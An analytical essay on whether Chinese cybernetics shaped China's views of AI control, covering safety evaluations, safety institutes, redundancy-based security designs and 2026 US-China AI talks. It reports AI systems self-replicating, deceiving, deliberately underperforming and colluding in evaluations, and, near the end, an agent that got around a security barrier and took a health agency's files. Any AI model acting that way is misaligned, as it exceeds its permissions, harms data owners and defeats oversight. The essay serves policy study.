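| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden objective during development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberately underperforming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
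| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, correcting laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models scored worse on safety than older ones in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, the imbalance Zhou had complained of. The results are already dated, since the newest models tested are from the first half of 2025. Concordia AI now runs a separate monitoring platform. According to its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

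An engineer would recognise the zones as a form of feedback, but the corrective action is weak. None of the 18 models was the laboratory's own, so a red result would not have obliged anyone to stop. A framework is more likely to affect releases if a developer helps to write it. The Beijing developer Z.AI did so in November 2026, when it worked with Concordia AI to produce the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for models that anyone can download.

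### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, which China also attended. Several Chinese scientists wanted China to have one too. Singer and colleagues trace the first public sign of this to a BAAI conference in June 2024, where Chinese panellists responded warmly to a suggestion from Tegmark. In July the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it should cover. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes and websites, each apparently hoping to become the national institute.

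The outcome was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose between them. In the association's Chinese name, "development" comes before "safety". Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads a security centre at Tsinghua, presented the association as the equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes.

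CnAISDA was much smaller than the British institute, which had over 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its main task was to represent China abroad, while its members kept testing models separately. Its official status was unclear until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, a state planning commission official, said its founders had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that he also praised the AI-45° Law.

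Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety spread to China largely through international contacts, and then took a form that suited Chinese politics. They base this on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. Company promises followed the same pattern. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish safety thresholds, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. In December, a Chinese industry alliance issued its own commitments, signed by 17 companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Five more joined in July 2025.

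The study is biased by its choice of subject, because people who create an association for dealing with foreigners will have foreign contacts wherever their ideas came from. Singer and colleagues themselves describe some concern as developing inside China from the late 2010s. But the 2021 paper serves as a check, because it predates the summits and takes most of its account of loss of control from Bostrom, which shows that the ideas reached China through books before the meetings began. The contacts have since become routine. Yao, Xue and Zhou Bowen sit with Bengio and Tegmark on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a section on assessing loss of control.

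### Control engineers on AI safety

If cybernetics shaped Chinese thinking about loss of control, its influence should be easiest to see in scientists who came to AI from automation. Zheng Nanning is the most politically important of them. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and has headed the Chinese Association of Automation, whose first president was Qian. At the Shanghai conference that July, he warned that AI in charge of its own training would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also thought hurried deployment would weaken human oversight. Concordia AI notes that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

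Zheng's career connects Qian's field to the leadership more directly than anything in the policy documents, but his argument doesn't draw on that field. He makes the same claim that Liu and colleagues had made in 2021, that self-improvement will outpace human understanding, and this claim requires no knowledge of feedback or controllability.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua helped to set up the university's group on AI and intelligent control in 1978, advised the 863 Programme on robots, and attended the 1997 meeting on Qian's complex systems. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes his view that machines cannot become intelligent if they "completely obey human 'control'", because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control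 while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unreliably and nobody can fully explain why.

This is an engineer's complaint, but Zhang's remedy comes from the history of AI. He wants a "third generation" of AI that combines the written rules of the old expert systems with learning from data. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

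Control theory could offer more than this. In 2000 Xie Liangliang and Guo Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked how much uncertainty feedback can deal with at all. Their system moves in steps:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

Here y is what the controller measures, u is its correction, w is a disturbance of limited size, and f is an unknown function. The only information given about f is that two states a distance d apart will be at most Ld + c apart one step later, before any correction or disturbance, where L and c are constants. Xie and Guo proved that if L is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, one feedback rule can keep every such system within bounds. If L is any larger, every rule fails on at least one of them.

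A result of this kind would be valuable for AI because it would separate systems that a good enough controller can handle from those where no controller can guarantee success. But someone would first have to decide which measurement of a language model counts as y, and then find L. The 2021 paper doesn't attempt anything similar and contains no equations.

### Wu Jiangxing's endogenous security

The clearest example of a method drawn from cybernetics comes from computer security. Wu Jiangxing, a communications engineer who made his career at the army's information engineering university, assumes that every complex program contains flaws or backdoors its owner has not found. He calls his answer "endogenous security" (*neisheng anquan*, 内生安全) because it relies on the system's structure rather than on protection added afterwards, such as antivirus software.

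In Wu's design, several programs do the same job in different ways, for example on different processors and operating systems. A dispatcher sends each request to all of them, and an arbiter compares their answers and passes on the majority answer. If one program's answer differs, a controller takes that program out of service, cleans or replaces it, and checks whether the answers now match. The controller also changes the mix of programs from time to time so that an attacker cannot study a fixed target. Wu describes this as a form of robust control, the branch of control theory for systems whose behaviour the designer knows only roughly.

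The voting is close to the method in the last chapter of Qian's *Engineering Cybernetics*. That method needs the copies to fail independently, and Wu tries to ensure this by making them different. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one program, and three programs fail independently, the chance of fooling at least two is 2.8 per cent.

Wu has extended the approach to AI, where independence is harder to achieve because developers train most language models on much the same text by much the same methods. If half of that 10 per cent comes from weaknesses that all three models share, the chance of fooling the majority is about 5.8 per cent, twice as high as it would be if their weaknesses were independent. Voting also requires answers that an arbiter can compare. Three models can vote on whether a command is safe to run, but voting is harder to use for written text because they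 will rarely write the same paragraph. The design protects against a model that differs from the others, so it would not help if all three had learned to resist being shut down.

Wu's term may be a source for official language, since the "inherent" risks in both TC260's frameworks and Xi's July 2026 speech are *neisheng* risks in Chinese. DigiChina's contributors point out that Xi paired these with "secondary" (*yansheng*, 衍生) risks. That pairing is closer to the work of Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping build China's internet filter. In a 2020 book on AI security, Fang separated *neisheng* problems, which come from weaknesses in the technology itself, from *yansheng* problems, which the technology causes elsewhere.

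TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* similarly distinguishes risks inherent in the technology from risks in how it is applied. Fang is therefore a more likely source than Wu, though the drafters may not have drawn on either, since *neisheng* is an ordinary technical word that Chinese economists use for "endogenous" growth. Yang and colleagues use "endogenous" in Wu's more hopeful sense, for safety that developers build into a model, but their techniques, such as training on human feedback, are standard in AI research.

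### Where Qian's field is still cited

Engineers still name Qian's field, engineering cybernetics, as a foundation of new work. In *Evolving Intelligent Complex Systems via Intellicise Networks*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) design communication networks that send only the information a task requires. If a robot needs to know that a door is open, for instance, the network could send that fact instead of the whole video. They name four theories as the basis of their design, including cybernetics, under which they list engineering cybernetics first.

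They mainly take from engineering cybernetics the closed loop, in which the network monitors how well it is serving its users and adjusts itself. They could have found this in any textbook on control, so they use engineering cybernetics more as a reference than as a method. The loop is also meant to let the network organise itself with less human management, which is a different purpose from that of the AI safety researchers.

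## Does the tradition explain Chinese views of AI control?

Several writers have traced the way the Party governs China today back to Qian's work on missiles. Most were writing about birth policy, policing or social credit, so applying their evidence to AI requires some care.

### The case for a line from Qian to the present

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh made the earliest detailed case in her work on Song Jian's population model. According to a UC Irvine notice about her book, *New book explores China's one-child policy* (2008), her larger claim is that policymaking by aerospace engineers created a "technoscientific state". But Greenhalgh had already argued in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) that the policy's core ideas came from Western science. In *Missile Science, Population Science*, she calls Song's version a "Sinified cybernetics of population".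 If she is right, the tradition was partly imported from the start, so it is awkward to treat Chinese cybernetics and foreign influence as separate causes.

In a 2017 study of social management, Samantha Hoffman goes further, claiming that Song's and Qian's work strongly influenced China's current system. Hoffman describes that system using a model from IBM, which proposed "autonomic" computers in 2001. The name comes from the part of the nervous system that keeps the heart beating without conscious effort. An autonomic computer would configure, heal, optimise and protect itself. For each task, it would monitor its own condition, analyse the readings, plan a change and carry it out. For example, a server with a failing disk would copy the data elsewhere before the disk stopped working.

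Hoffman matches each task with a part of Chinese government. Reorganised security agencies do the configuring, and grid policing does the healing. The social credit system, which rewards and punishes people and firms for their conduct, does the optimising. Preparations for emergencies and war do the protecting.

Hoffman chose the model for the comparison, and IBM proposed it in 2001, seventeen years after Qian lectured Chinese officials, so the match can't show where their ideas came from. The match is also loose. She finds the four tasks in phrases from the 2011 Five-Year Plan, such as "dynamic management" and "emergency response". With some effort, one could also match IBM's list to the four parts of American disaster agencies' work (mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery).

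Hoffman's historical argument is stronger, but it also supports a rival explanation. She treats social management as an extension of Mao's "mass line", in which officials collect people's opinions, turn them into policy and take the policy back to the people. Mao set out this loop in 1943, five years before Wiener published *Cybernetics*. She therefore sees the turn to systems engineering as "a natural progression" from what the Party was already doing. If so, Qian supplied better tools and a scientific vocabulary for something the Party would probably have done anyway.

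Dylan Levi King's 2022 history in Palladium describes the cyberneticians' work in other fields. After the population model, Song's team built a model for gradually freeing state-controlled prices. It had 114 equations, covered more than 200 items, and let planners vary prices, wage rises and taxes. In 1984 Song proposed in the *People's Daily* that a central authority should manage the government's decisions in this way.

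King thinks the grand plans failed because the planners lacked reliable "sensors" and "effectors". They could not see what was happening in the villages or make officials and families do what the plan required. Policing went better because it was a core function of the state and officials knew what they had to do. In the 1983 "Strike Hard" campaign, a Beijing constable could report suspects still at large to the station, which passed the information to higher levels and received more in return. King connects this with "legal systems engineering", Qian's extension of his methods to law, and considers it the cyberneticians' most lasting legacy in government.

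Police forces everywhere pass names up and down a chain of command, so the campaign alone would prove little. The claim is more credible because specialists in legal systems engineering acknowledge Qian's influence. That influence could also have reached AI policy through the police ministry, which co-signed the 2023 rules on generative AI. But those rules deal mainly with content, and the co-signature is weak evidence that the ministry helped draft them.

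Adam Knight's 2025 thesis covers the longest period. According to Knight, the cyberneticians of the 1980s described the nation as a machine that experts could adjust and upgrade, and this idea merged with the Party's Marxist-Leninist belief that it could engineer society. Knight follows the result through to the "smart" systems being built in about 500 municipalities, which combine cameras, sensors and AI to manage traffic, pollution and public services.

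Knight also holds that ideology matters "above all else" and records much foreign inspiration. The scientists who proposed the 863 Programme had America's Strategic Defense Initiative in mind, and the planners of China's government computer networks in the 1990s borrowed the language of the American "information superhighway". Wang Huning, a senior adviser to Xi and his two predecessors, repeatedly cites Alvin Toffler.

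*Cybernetics and Comprehensive National Power* (Ford, Schurtz and Quam, 2025) extends the subject to China's grand strategy of "national rejuvenation". *Machine Decision is Not Final* (Urbanomic, 2025), the book in this group that is about AI, is more cautious. It is a largely philosophical and cultural collection, with essays such as "The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence". Its chapter on Qian, *Between the Human and the Machinic*, treats the idea of a distinctively Chinese AI as a question that still needs careful historical work.

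Greenhalgh, Hoffman, King and Knight all write about how a government uses science and machines to manage people. Human control of AI is about people managing machines, and a government can be expert at using technology to manage people without having any particular ideas about how to control the technology itself. A city that runs its traffic lights with AI wants the software to be accurate and available, but it need not have a view on what to do if the software resists being switched off. Using the lineage to explain Chinese views of AI control therefore extends this scholarship and needs its own evidence.

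### What would count as evidence

A resemblance between Chinese AI policy and Qian's ideas supports the view that his tradition shaped the policy if it meets three conditions. The shared feature must not also appear in the policies of governments without the tradition. There must be a documented link between the tradition and the policy, such as an official who trained under Qian's colleagues or a drafter who cites them. And no other explanation may account for the feature equally well.

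A Chinese regulation would pass this test, for instance, if it required developers to prove that a stop command works in every state a model can reach, it cited *Engineering Cybernetics* for the method, and foreign regulators required nothing similar.

The conditions are strict because weak resemblances add up more slowly than they seem to. Suppose a reader starts out giving the lineage explanation a 50 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that a government steeped in cybernetics would have a 90 per cent chance of demanding human control of AI, and one without the tradition an 80 per cent chance. Learning that China makes this demand multiplies the odds by 90/80, which moves the reader from 50 to 53 per cent. Six features of this strength would bring the reader to 67 per cent if they were independent, but they are not, because a government that likes to plan usually likes to monitor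 as well.

A citation of Qian would be much stronger evidence. If, to use invented figures, drafters in his tradition named him 30 per cent of the time and other drafters 1 per cent, a single citation would raise the same reader's confidence from 50 to 97 per cent. Not finding his name would lower it only to 41 per cent, because most drafters in the tradition wouldn't have named him either. So his absence from the main AI policy documents counts against the lineage explanation but doesn't rule it out.

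### Human control outside China

Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave one of the early warnings about machines that people cannot control. In *Science* in 1960, he discussed a program by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel that had learned to beat Samuel at draughts. Wiener argued that people might understand such machines too slowly to correct them in time, so they should be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and can only carry out its programmers' intentions. Chinese officials of the time, who held that machines are still machines, would have agreed with Samuel.

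English-speaking researchers later called this the "control problem". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects nearly forty definitions of it and of related terms. One is the question of how systems of any intelligence can "remain strictly under human control", which is close to the formula a Chinese expert committee adopted in 2021. Another comes from Google's 2018 AI principles, in which the company promised technologies "subject to appropriate human direction and control". A third names Alan Turing, Wiener and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as forerunners.

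Yampolskiy quotes the control engineer Edwin Chong, who wrote as president of the IEEE Control Systems Society that the AI control problem arises from the "lack of controllability of machines" and called it a problem of "controlling controllers". A missile's controller corrects the rest of the system, but an advanced AI is a controller that may itself need correcting. Chong's remark connects control engineering with AI control more directly than anything in the Chinese policy documents. The link between cybernetics and the fear of losing control of AI is easier to document in the United States than in China.

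Western governments also call for human control of AI. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for military AI, the last of which is that it must be "governable". This means that engineers must build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, such as those used in hiring or policing. Article 14 mentions a "stop" button and warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Act is legally binding, unlike the Chinese texts that call for human control.

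Russia is in some ways a better comparison, because the Soviet state embraced cybernetics earlier and more openly than China did. The Party programme of 1961 endorsed it, and the mathematician Viktor Glushkov designed a national computer network to manage the whole planned economy, though the leadership declined to fund the network in full. If a history of state support for cybernetics leads a government to stress control of AI, Russia should stress it too.

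The tradition explains Chinese views of AI control to some extent. Russia's 2019 AI strategy includes technological sovereignty among its principles. A voluntary code of ethics that large Russian companies signed in 2021 calls for human supervision of AI and has a clause on controlling recursive self-improvement. It also says the state should control the use of "strong" AI, which is more explicit about who is in control than Chinese documents usually are.

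The comparison with Russia can't isolate the effect of cybernetics, however, because Russia, like China, has an authoritarian government and depends on foreign chips. The United States and the European Union are more informative comparisons. Neither is under one-party rule, and American firms design most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet both ask for human control and a way to switch systems off. China's demands for the same things therefore don't require an explanation specific to China.

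### Rival explanations

Many foreign scholars would say that Chinese AI policy serves the Party's hold on power. This view explains the binding rules on content very well, and also the essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first among the risks of AI.

Chen and Xu object in *State, society, and market* that such an explanation can be made to fit almost anything. A policy that helps the digital economy can be explained by the Party's need for growth to remain legitimate, and technology that benefits ordinary people by its need for a contented society. Evidence that doesn't fit tends to be left out of the discussion.

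Chen and Xu examine the protection of minors and the regulation of content, and conclude that the state, companies and social groups shaped the rules together. Much of this involved adapting older tools. Regulators had developed identity checks and content moderation for the internet and then applied them to AI, while companies such as ByteDance wrote their own community rules.

China's recent ban on AI partners for minors fits their account, since parents' worries are enough to explain it. But they define AI governance broadly enough to include internet platforms in general, and leave politically sensitive areas for separate study. So they make a good case that Party control does not explain everything, but do not show how much it explains about the control of advanced AI.

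Their objection also applies to loose versions of the lineage explanation, which fit opposite policies and so gain no support from whichever one Beijing adopts. If Beijing plans AI from the centre, an advocate can point to Qian's overall design department, and if it lets cities experiment, the advocate can point to feedback. Strict rules can likewise be traced to the idea of control, and light ones to self-organisation.

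Lee offers a more specific version of the Party control explanation. Americans debate safety versus speed, or how fast the most capable models should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. In Lee's reading, the main debate in China is about control versus speed. The control side worries that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order. Local officials add to the pressure for speed because they want computing centres and adoption figures to show their superiors.

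A third group, Chinese researchers who worry about the most advanced models, has much less institutional power. Lee also finds little sign in public military doctrine that the army wants restraint. "Intelligentisation", the military use of AI, became a formal objective in a 2019 defence white paper.

Unlike the others, Lee's reading explains why rules on content are compulsory while almost everything on loss of control is advice. A model that insults the leadership threatens what the control ministries care about today, and a rule against it barely slows adoption. A compulsory test of whether agents obey a stop command might delay products to guard against a danger that neither camp puts first. However, the two camps overlap. Lee also writes for an American organisation that promotes American competitiveness, and so may be inclined to see the Chinese debate as a matter of regime security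 and industrial strength.

Technological independence and borrowing from abroad explain less of the policy, but the evidence for them is more direct. Procurement rules made *kekong* a policy term before the first national AI plan. Ideas about the dangers of advanced AI reached China largely through international contacts, according to the Carnegie study of China's AI safety institute.

### Six features of Chinese policy

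An advocate of the lineage explanation could cite six features of how China talks about and governs AI, but none of them meets all three conditions.

| Feature | Distinctive? | Channel from Qian's circle? | Strongest rival | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairing "safe" with "controllable" | Largely | None known | Technological independence | Rival explains it better |
| Confidence that AI is governable | No | None known | Industrial policy | No support |
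| Whole-system planning | Partly | Yes, for government in general | Party control | Some influence on language |
| People in the lead | No | Partial, through Dai Ruwei | Borrowing from abroad | Minor influence possible |
| Continuous monitoring and adjustment | No | Yes for policing, none known for AI | Party control and ordinary regulation | No support |
| Refusal to slow down | No | None known | Industrial policy | Tradition suggests the opposite |

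The pairing of "safe" with "controllable" is the most distinctive of the six. The usual American formula is "safe, secure and trustworthy", which appears in the titles of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2024 United Nations resolution sponsored by the United States. Chinese officials tend to say "controllable" where Americans say "trustworthy". But the Chinese pairing, *anquan kekong*, was also in procurement rules before the 2017 AI plan. The verdict against the lineage explanation could change, because nobody has established who first used the phrase. If it was a control engineer in the missile industry, there would be a link to the tradition, though only for this phrase.

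Chinese confidence that people can govern AI is harder to establish as a fact. In an opinion piece for Asia Times, Jan Krikke contrasts Western alarm with a Chinese trust in human stewardship. He traces that trust to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, in which intelligence is continuous with nature and not a rival to humanity. This explanation is cultural and does not draw on Qian. Krikke recommends cybernetics as a third position that could reconcile the two sides, which would make little sense if the Chinese side were already cybernetic.

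The contrast itself is doubtful. An extract from *Machine Decision is Not Final*, published in Big Think, points out that some worries about technology are close to universal, and cites the warning against "clever machines" in the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism. In the passage, an old gardener carries water to his plots in a jar. A passer-by recommends a device that would do the work of a hundred trips, and the gardener replies that people who use machines end up with the hearts of machines.

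Present-day opinion doesn't divide neatly by country either. Andrew Yao has warned in Shanghai that AI might eliminate humanity, while OpenAI announced in 2023 that it aimed to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. Yampolskiy, in Kentucky, argues that full control is impossible, and that exact obedience would be a poor goal anyway because human orders are ambiguous and contradictory.

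It is also hard to trace Chinese confidence about controlling AI to Qian, because by 1990 he had given up his earlier belief that engineers could plan a society the way they plan a satellite launch. Someone who had learned from his later work would probably be modest about governing AI.

Whole-system planning has the best-documented connection with Qian. Hu Jintao remembered Qian's lecture, the Central Party School taught his ideas, and Xi describes reform as systems engineering. But Leninist parties planned whole economies before cybernetics existed.

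AI regulation is also one of the less systematic parts of Chinese government. Chen and Xu describe it as a collection of separate areas with piecemeal legislation. China still has no general AI law, and rival institutes in Beijing and Shanghai competed to represent the country on AI safety. The European Union, by contrast, wrote one law for AI across the whole economy. If Qian's ideas governed this field, one would expect China to have an overall design department for AI that had authority over every agency's rules and had settled the conflict between control and speed.

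The formula "people in the lead" passed from Qian to Dai Ruwei and the Institute of Automation, and a similar idea entered the 2017 plan through Pan Yunhe's hybrids of human and machine intelligence. But Qian may have taken the idea from American cybernetics. Knight, following the historians Wang and Jiang, writes that Soviet cybernetics concentrated on abstract models, while the American school Qian knew from his wartime work emphasised the role of "man" in decisions. This combination of human judgement and calculation deeply influenced his later theory of systems.

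Monitoring and adjustment are central to cybernetics, but their presence in Chinese AI policy is weak evidence of its influence because other regulators use them too. TC260 revises its framework every September and wants regulators to detect new risks and respond quickly. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk in a "continuous iterative process" and to keep collecting data on how their products perform after sale. Aviation and drug regulators worked this way long before AI. King's account of legal systems engineering describes a way the tradition could have brought monitoring and adjustment into Chinese policing, but TC260 calls its own method "agile governance", a term it took from elsewhere.

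China's refusal to slow AI development is the feature the tradition explains worst. Control engineers have a standard reason to slow a process down, which is that corrections arrive late. Suppose an error grows at a rate a if left alone, and a regulator pushes back in proportion to the error as it was some time τ ago, because measuring it and responding take that long:

x'(t) = ax(t) − kx(t − τ)

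Here x is the error and k is the strength of the correction. If aτ is 1 or more, no value of k makes the error die away, because a weak correction cannot keep up with the growth and a strong one arrives too late and overshoots. An error that doubles every month can be brought under control if the delay is less than about six weeks. If the error starts to double every fortnight, the limit falls to about three weeks, and a regulator who needs a month to respond will fail however strong the correction. The regulator could fix this by responding faster or slowing the process down. A controller that could predict the error accurately would cope with longer delays, but nobody has the reliable model of AI development this would require.

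Wiener made much the same point in words in 1960, and TC260 partly makes it in its warning about self-improving AI. Yet when American AI company leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". President Trump, who has no known connection to cybernetics, also rejected it. Lee reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China took the same position. The State Council's targets for adopting AI agents are a more likely reason for China's refusal than anything Qian wrote.

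## Talks on human control between China and other countries, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Chinese diplomats have several times put Chinese ideas about controlling AI into wording that other governments would accept. The resulting texts usually commit governments to less than the word "control" implies.

### Bletchley and the scientists' red lines

On 1 November 2023, at a British summit at Bletchley Park, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration on AI safety. The signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and said that nobody fully understands what advanced models can do. This was ten months before TC260's first framework described AI escaping human control. The declaration commits governments only to identifying shared risks, developing their own policies and meeting again, and does not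 require them to test models or be able to switch them off.

China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. It signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

Scientists could be more specific because they were not speaking for governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and foreign researchers agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Chinese version also requires both approval and assistance. Unlike anything agreed at Bletchley, part of this rule could be tested, by giving a model access to a second computer and seeing whether it copies itself there.

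The rule on self-improvement is harder to apply. Suppose an engineer starts an automated training run in the evening, and by morning an AI has tried 40 changes to its successor and kept three. The engineer approved the run but not the three changes. It is unclear from the scientists' wording whether this counts as explicit approval, and the question has become more pressing as developers have AI do more of their research.

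The group met again in Venice that September and asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for "alignment and human control" of advanced systems and for red lines that outsiders could verify. These statements are not binding, but they have had some influence in China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory based its own red lines on them.

### The agreement on nuclear weapons

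President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. According to a chronology in CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, to discuss the risks and global governance of AI. In Lima that November, the two leaders agreed on the clearest statement about human control that their governments have made together.

In the White House's version, the leaders affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CCTV News gives the Chinese as 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. This can mean the same as the English, but it can also mean "maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would mean the leaders were keeping to an existing policy. Humans control the use of nuclear weapons under both readings, so the ambiguity probably does no harm here.

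The Lima agreement required little change in US policy. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. That policy is broader than the Lima agreement, which covers only the decision and not the information a president receives.

The difference matters because a person can make a decision that a machine has largely determined. Suppose an early warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a real attack comes on one day in a million. In a million days there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack. A president who receives an alarm and has ten minutes to respond should therefore assume it's almost certainly false. If he trusts the system and fires, a human has still controlled the decision. The two leaders didn't agree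 on any limits on AI in early warning or any way to inspect each other's command systems.

### A Chinese organisation for AI cooperation

China has also tried to build its own forum. At a conference in July 2025, the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The government published an action plan on global AI governance at the same conference. The plan's principles included *anquan kekong*, listed between development and fairness.

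The proposal was mainly about access to AI, especially for poorer countries that cannot train advanced models. Countries could support it without accepting any particular test of whether a model follows instructions. The proposal also suits China's preference for large forums in which the United States is one member among many. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI globally. He answered that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

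### The Washington summit and its two texts

Talks with the United States resumed in 2026 under President Trump. He and Xi agreed to them in principle in May, when Trump visited China, and their officials discussed AI in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. The commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI, but it was the first only under the trade mechanism, a qualification that Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) includes. Diplomats and national security officials had led the earlier meeting in Geneva. According to a CCTV News report, the New York talks were led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who were also negotiating tariffs.

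This gives the AI talks senior, busy sponsors who meet regularly. It also exposes the talks to trade disputes, since either government could postpone a discussion of AI agents escaping human control because of a disagreement over chips.

According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said before the summit that the two sides wanted an emergency hotline and a shared understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

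| | American text | China's English text | Chinese wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | 人工智能对话, "AI dialogue" |
| Status | Established | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In November |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" | 人工智能事件, "AI incidents" |
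| Mention of human control | None | None | None |

A meeting in October would have met the terms of the American text but not the Chinese one. More importantly, the two governments agreed only to exchange views on risks and benefits and to tell each other about incidents, and neither promised to control anything. Xi spoke about human control during the visit, while Trump had often dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes. Xi's remark is not part of the agreement.

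On 29 September, Trump ordered the American government to adopt "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general, on the ground that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. AI researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people, which is what Chinese and foreign scientists had been warning about. An "SI incident" could therefore mean either a mistake by an ordinary chatbot or an emergency involving a machine that nobody can stop.

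In this case, the term most likely to confuse negotiators was an American one, "super intelligence", which Trump used in place of "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said politely that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words. The ministry did not adopt the term, and Chinese texts have continued to use the ordinary word for AI.

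### What an incident channel can carry

CCTV News compares the channel with the hotline that Moscow and Washington opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline, which people call the "red telephone", was an encrypted telegraph link. It worked because each leader knew where his own missiles were, but an AI company may not know what its agents have done.

The same programme describes a case from June 2026. An OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security barrier stopped it. The agent got around the barrier, entered a government health agency's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September.

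A rule requiring governments to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would not have produced a warning before August, and governments could not have obeyed a rule that counted from the incident itself. The channel would also have connected Washington with Beijing, but Australia needed the warning. To shorten such delays, each country would have to use its own laws to make companies monitor their agents more closely and report to the government quickly.

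Accounts differ on whether the channel is working. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV News that, as he understood it, the channel was already operating. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Both accounts may be right, since the two governments could have opened the channel before agreeing on when to use it.

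Chinese participants seemed to understand the gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the negotiations and published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out what the November meeting might discuss. The two sides needed to decide which risks were major and what model behaviour counted as serious loss of control. They also had to agree which incidents to report, how soon and in how much detail, and what to do if a government failed to report one. Yuyuan Tantian said that the two sides could not coordinate at all if they defined "major risk" differently.

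### The dispute over slowing down

While officials prepared for the summit, Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November, Amodei rejected a general pause but proposed, among other measures, that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

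Such a wait would give people more time to find faults before an AI passed them on to its successor. But a country that waited alone would fall behind its rivals. If a new generation takes 120 days to build, a 75-day wait stretches the cycle to 195 days. A developer that waited would produce eight generations in the time a rival that didn't wait produced thirteen. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so the US government would want a similar promise from China and some way to check it.

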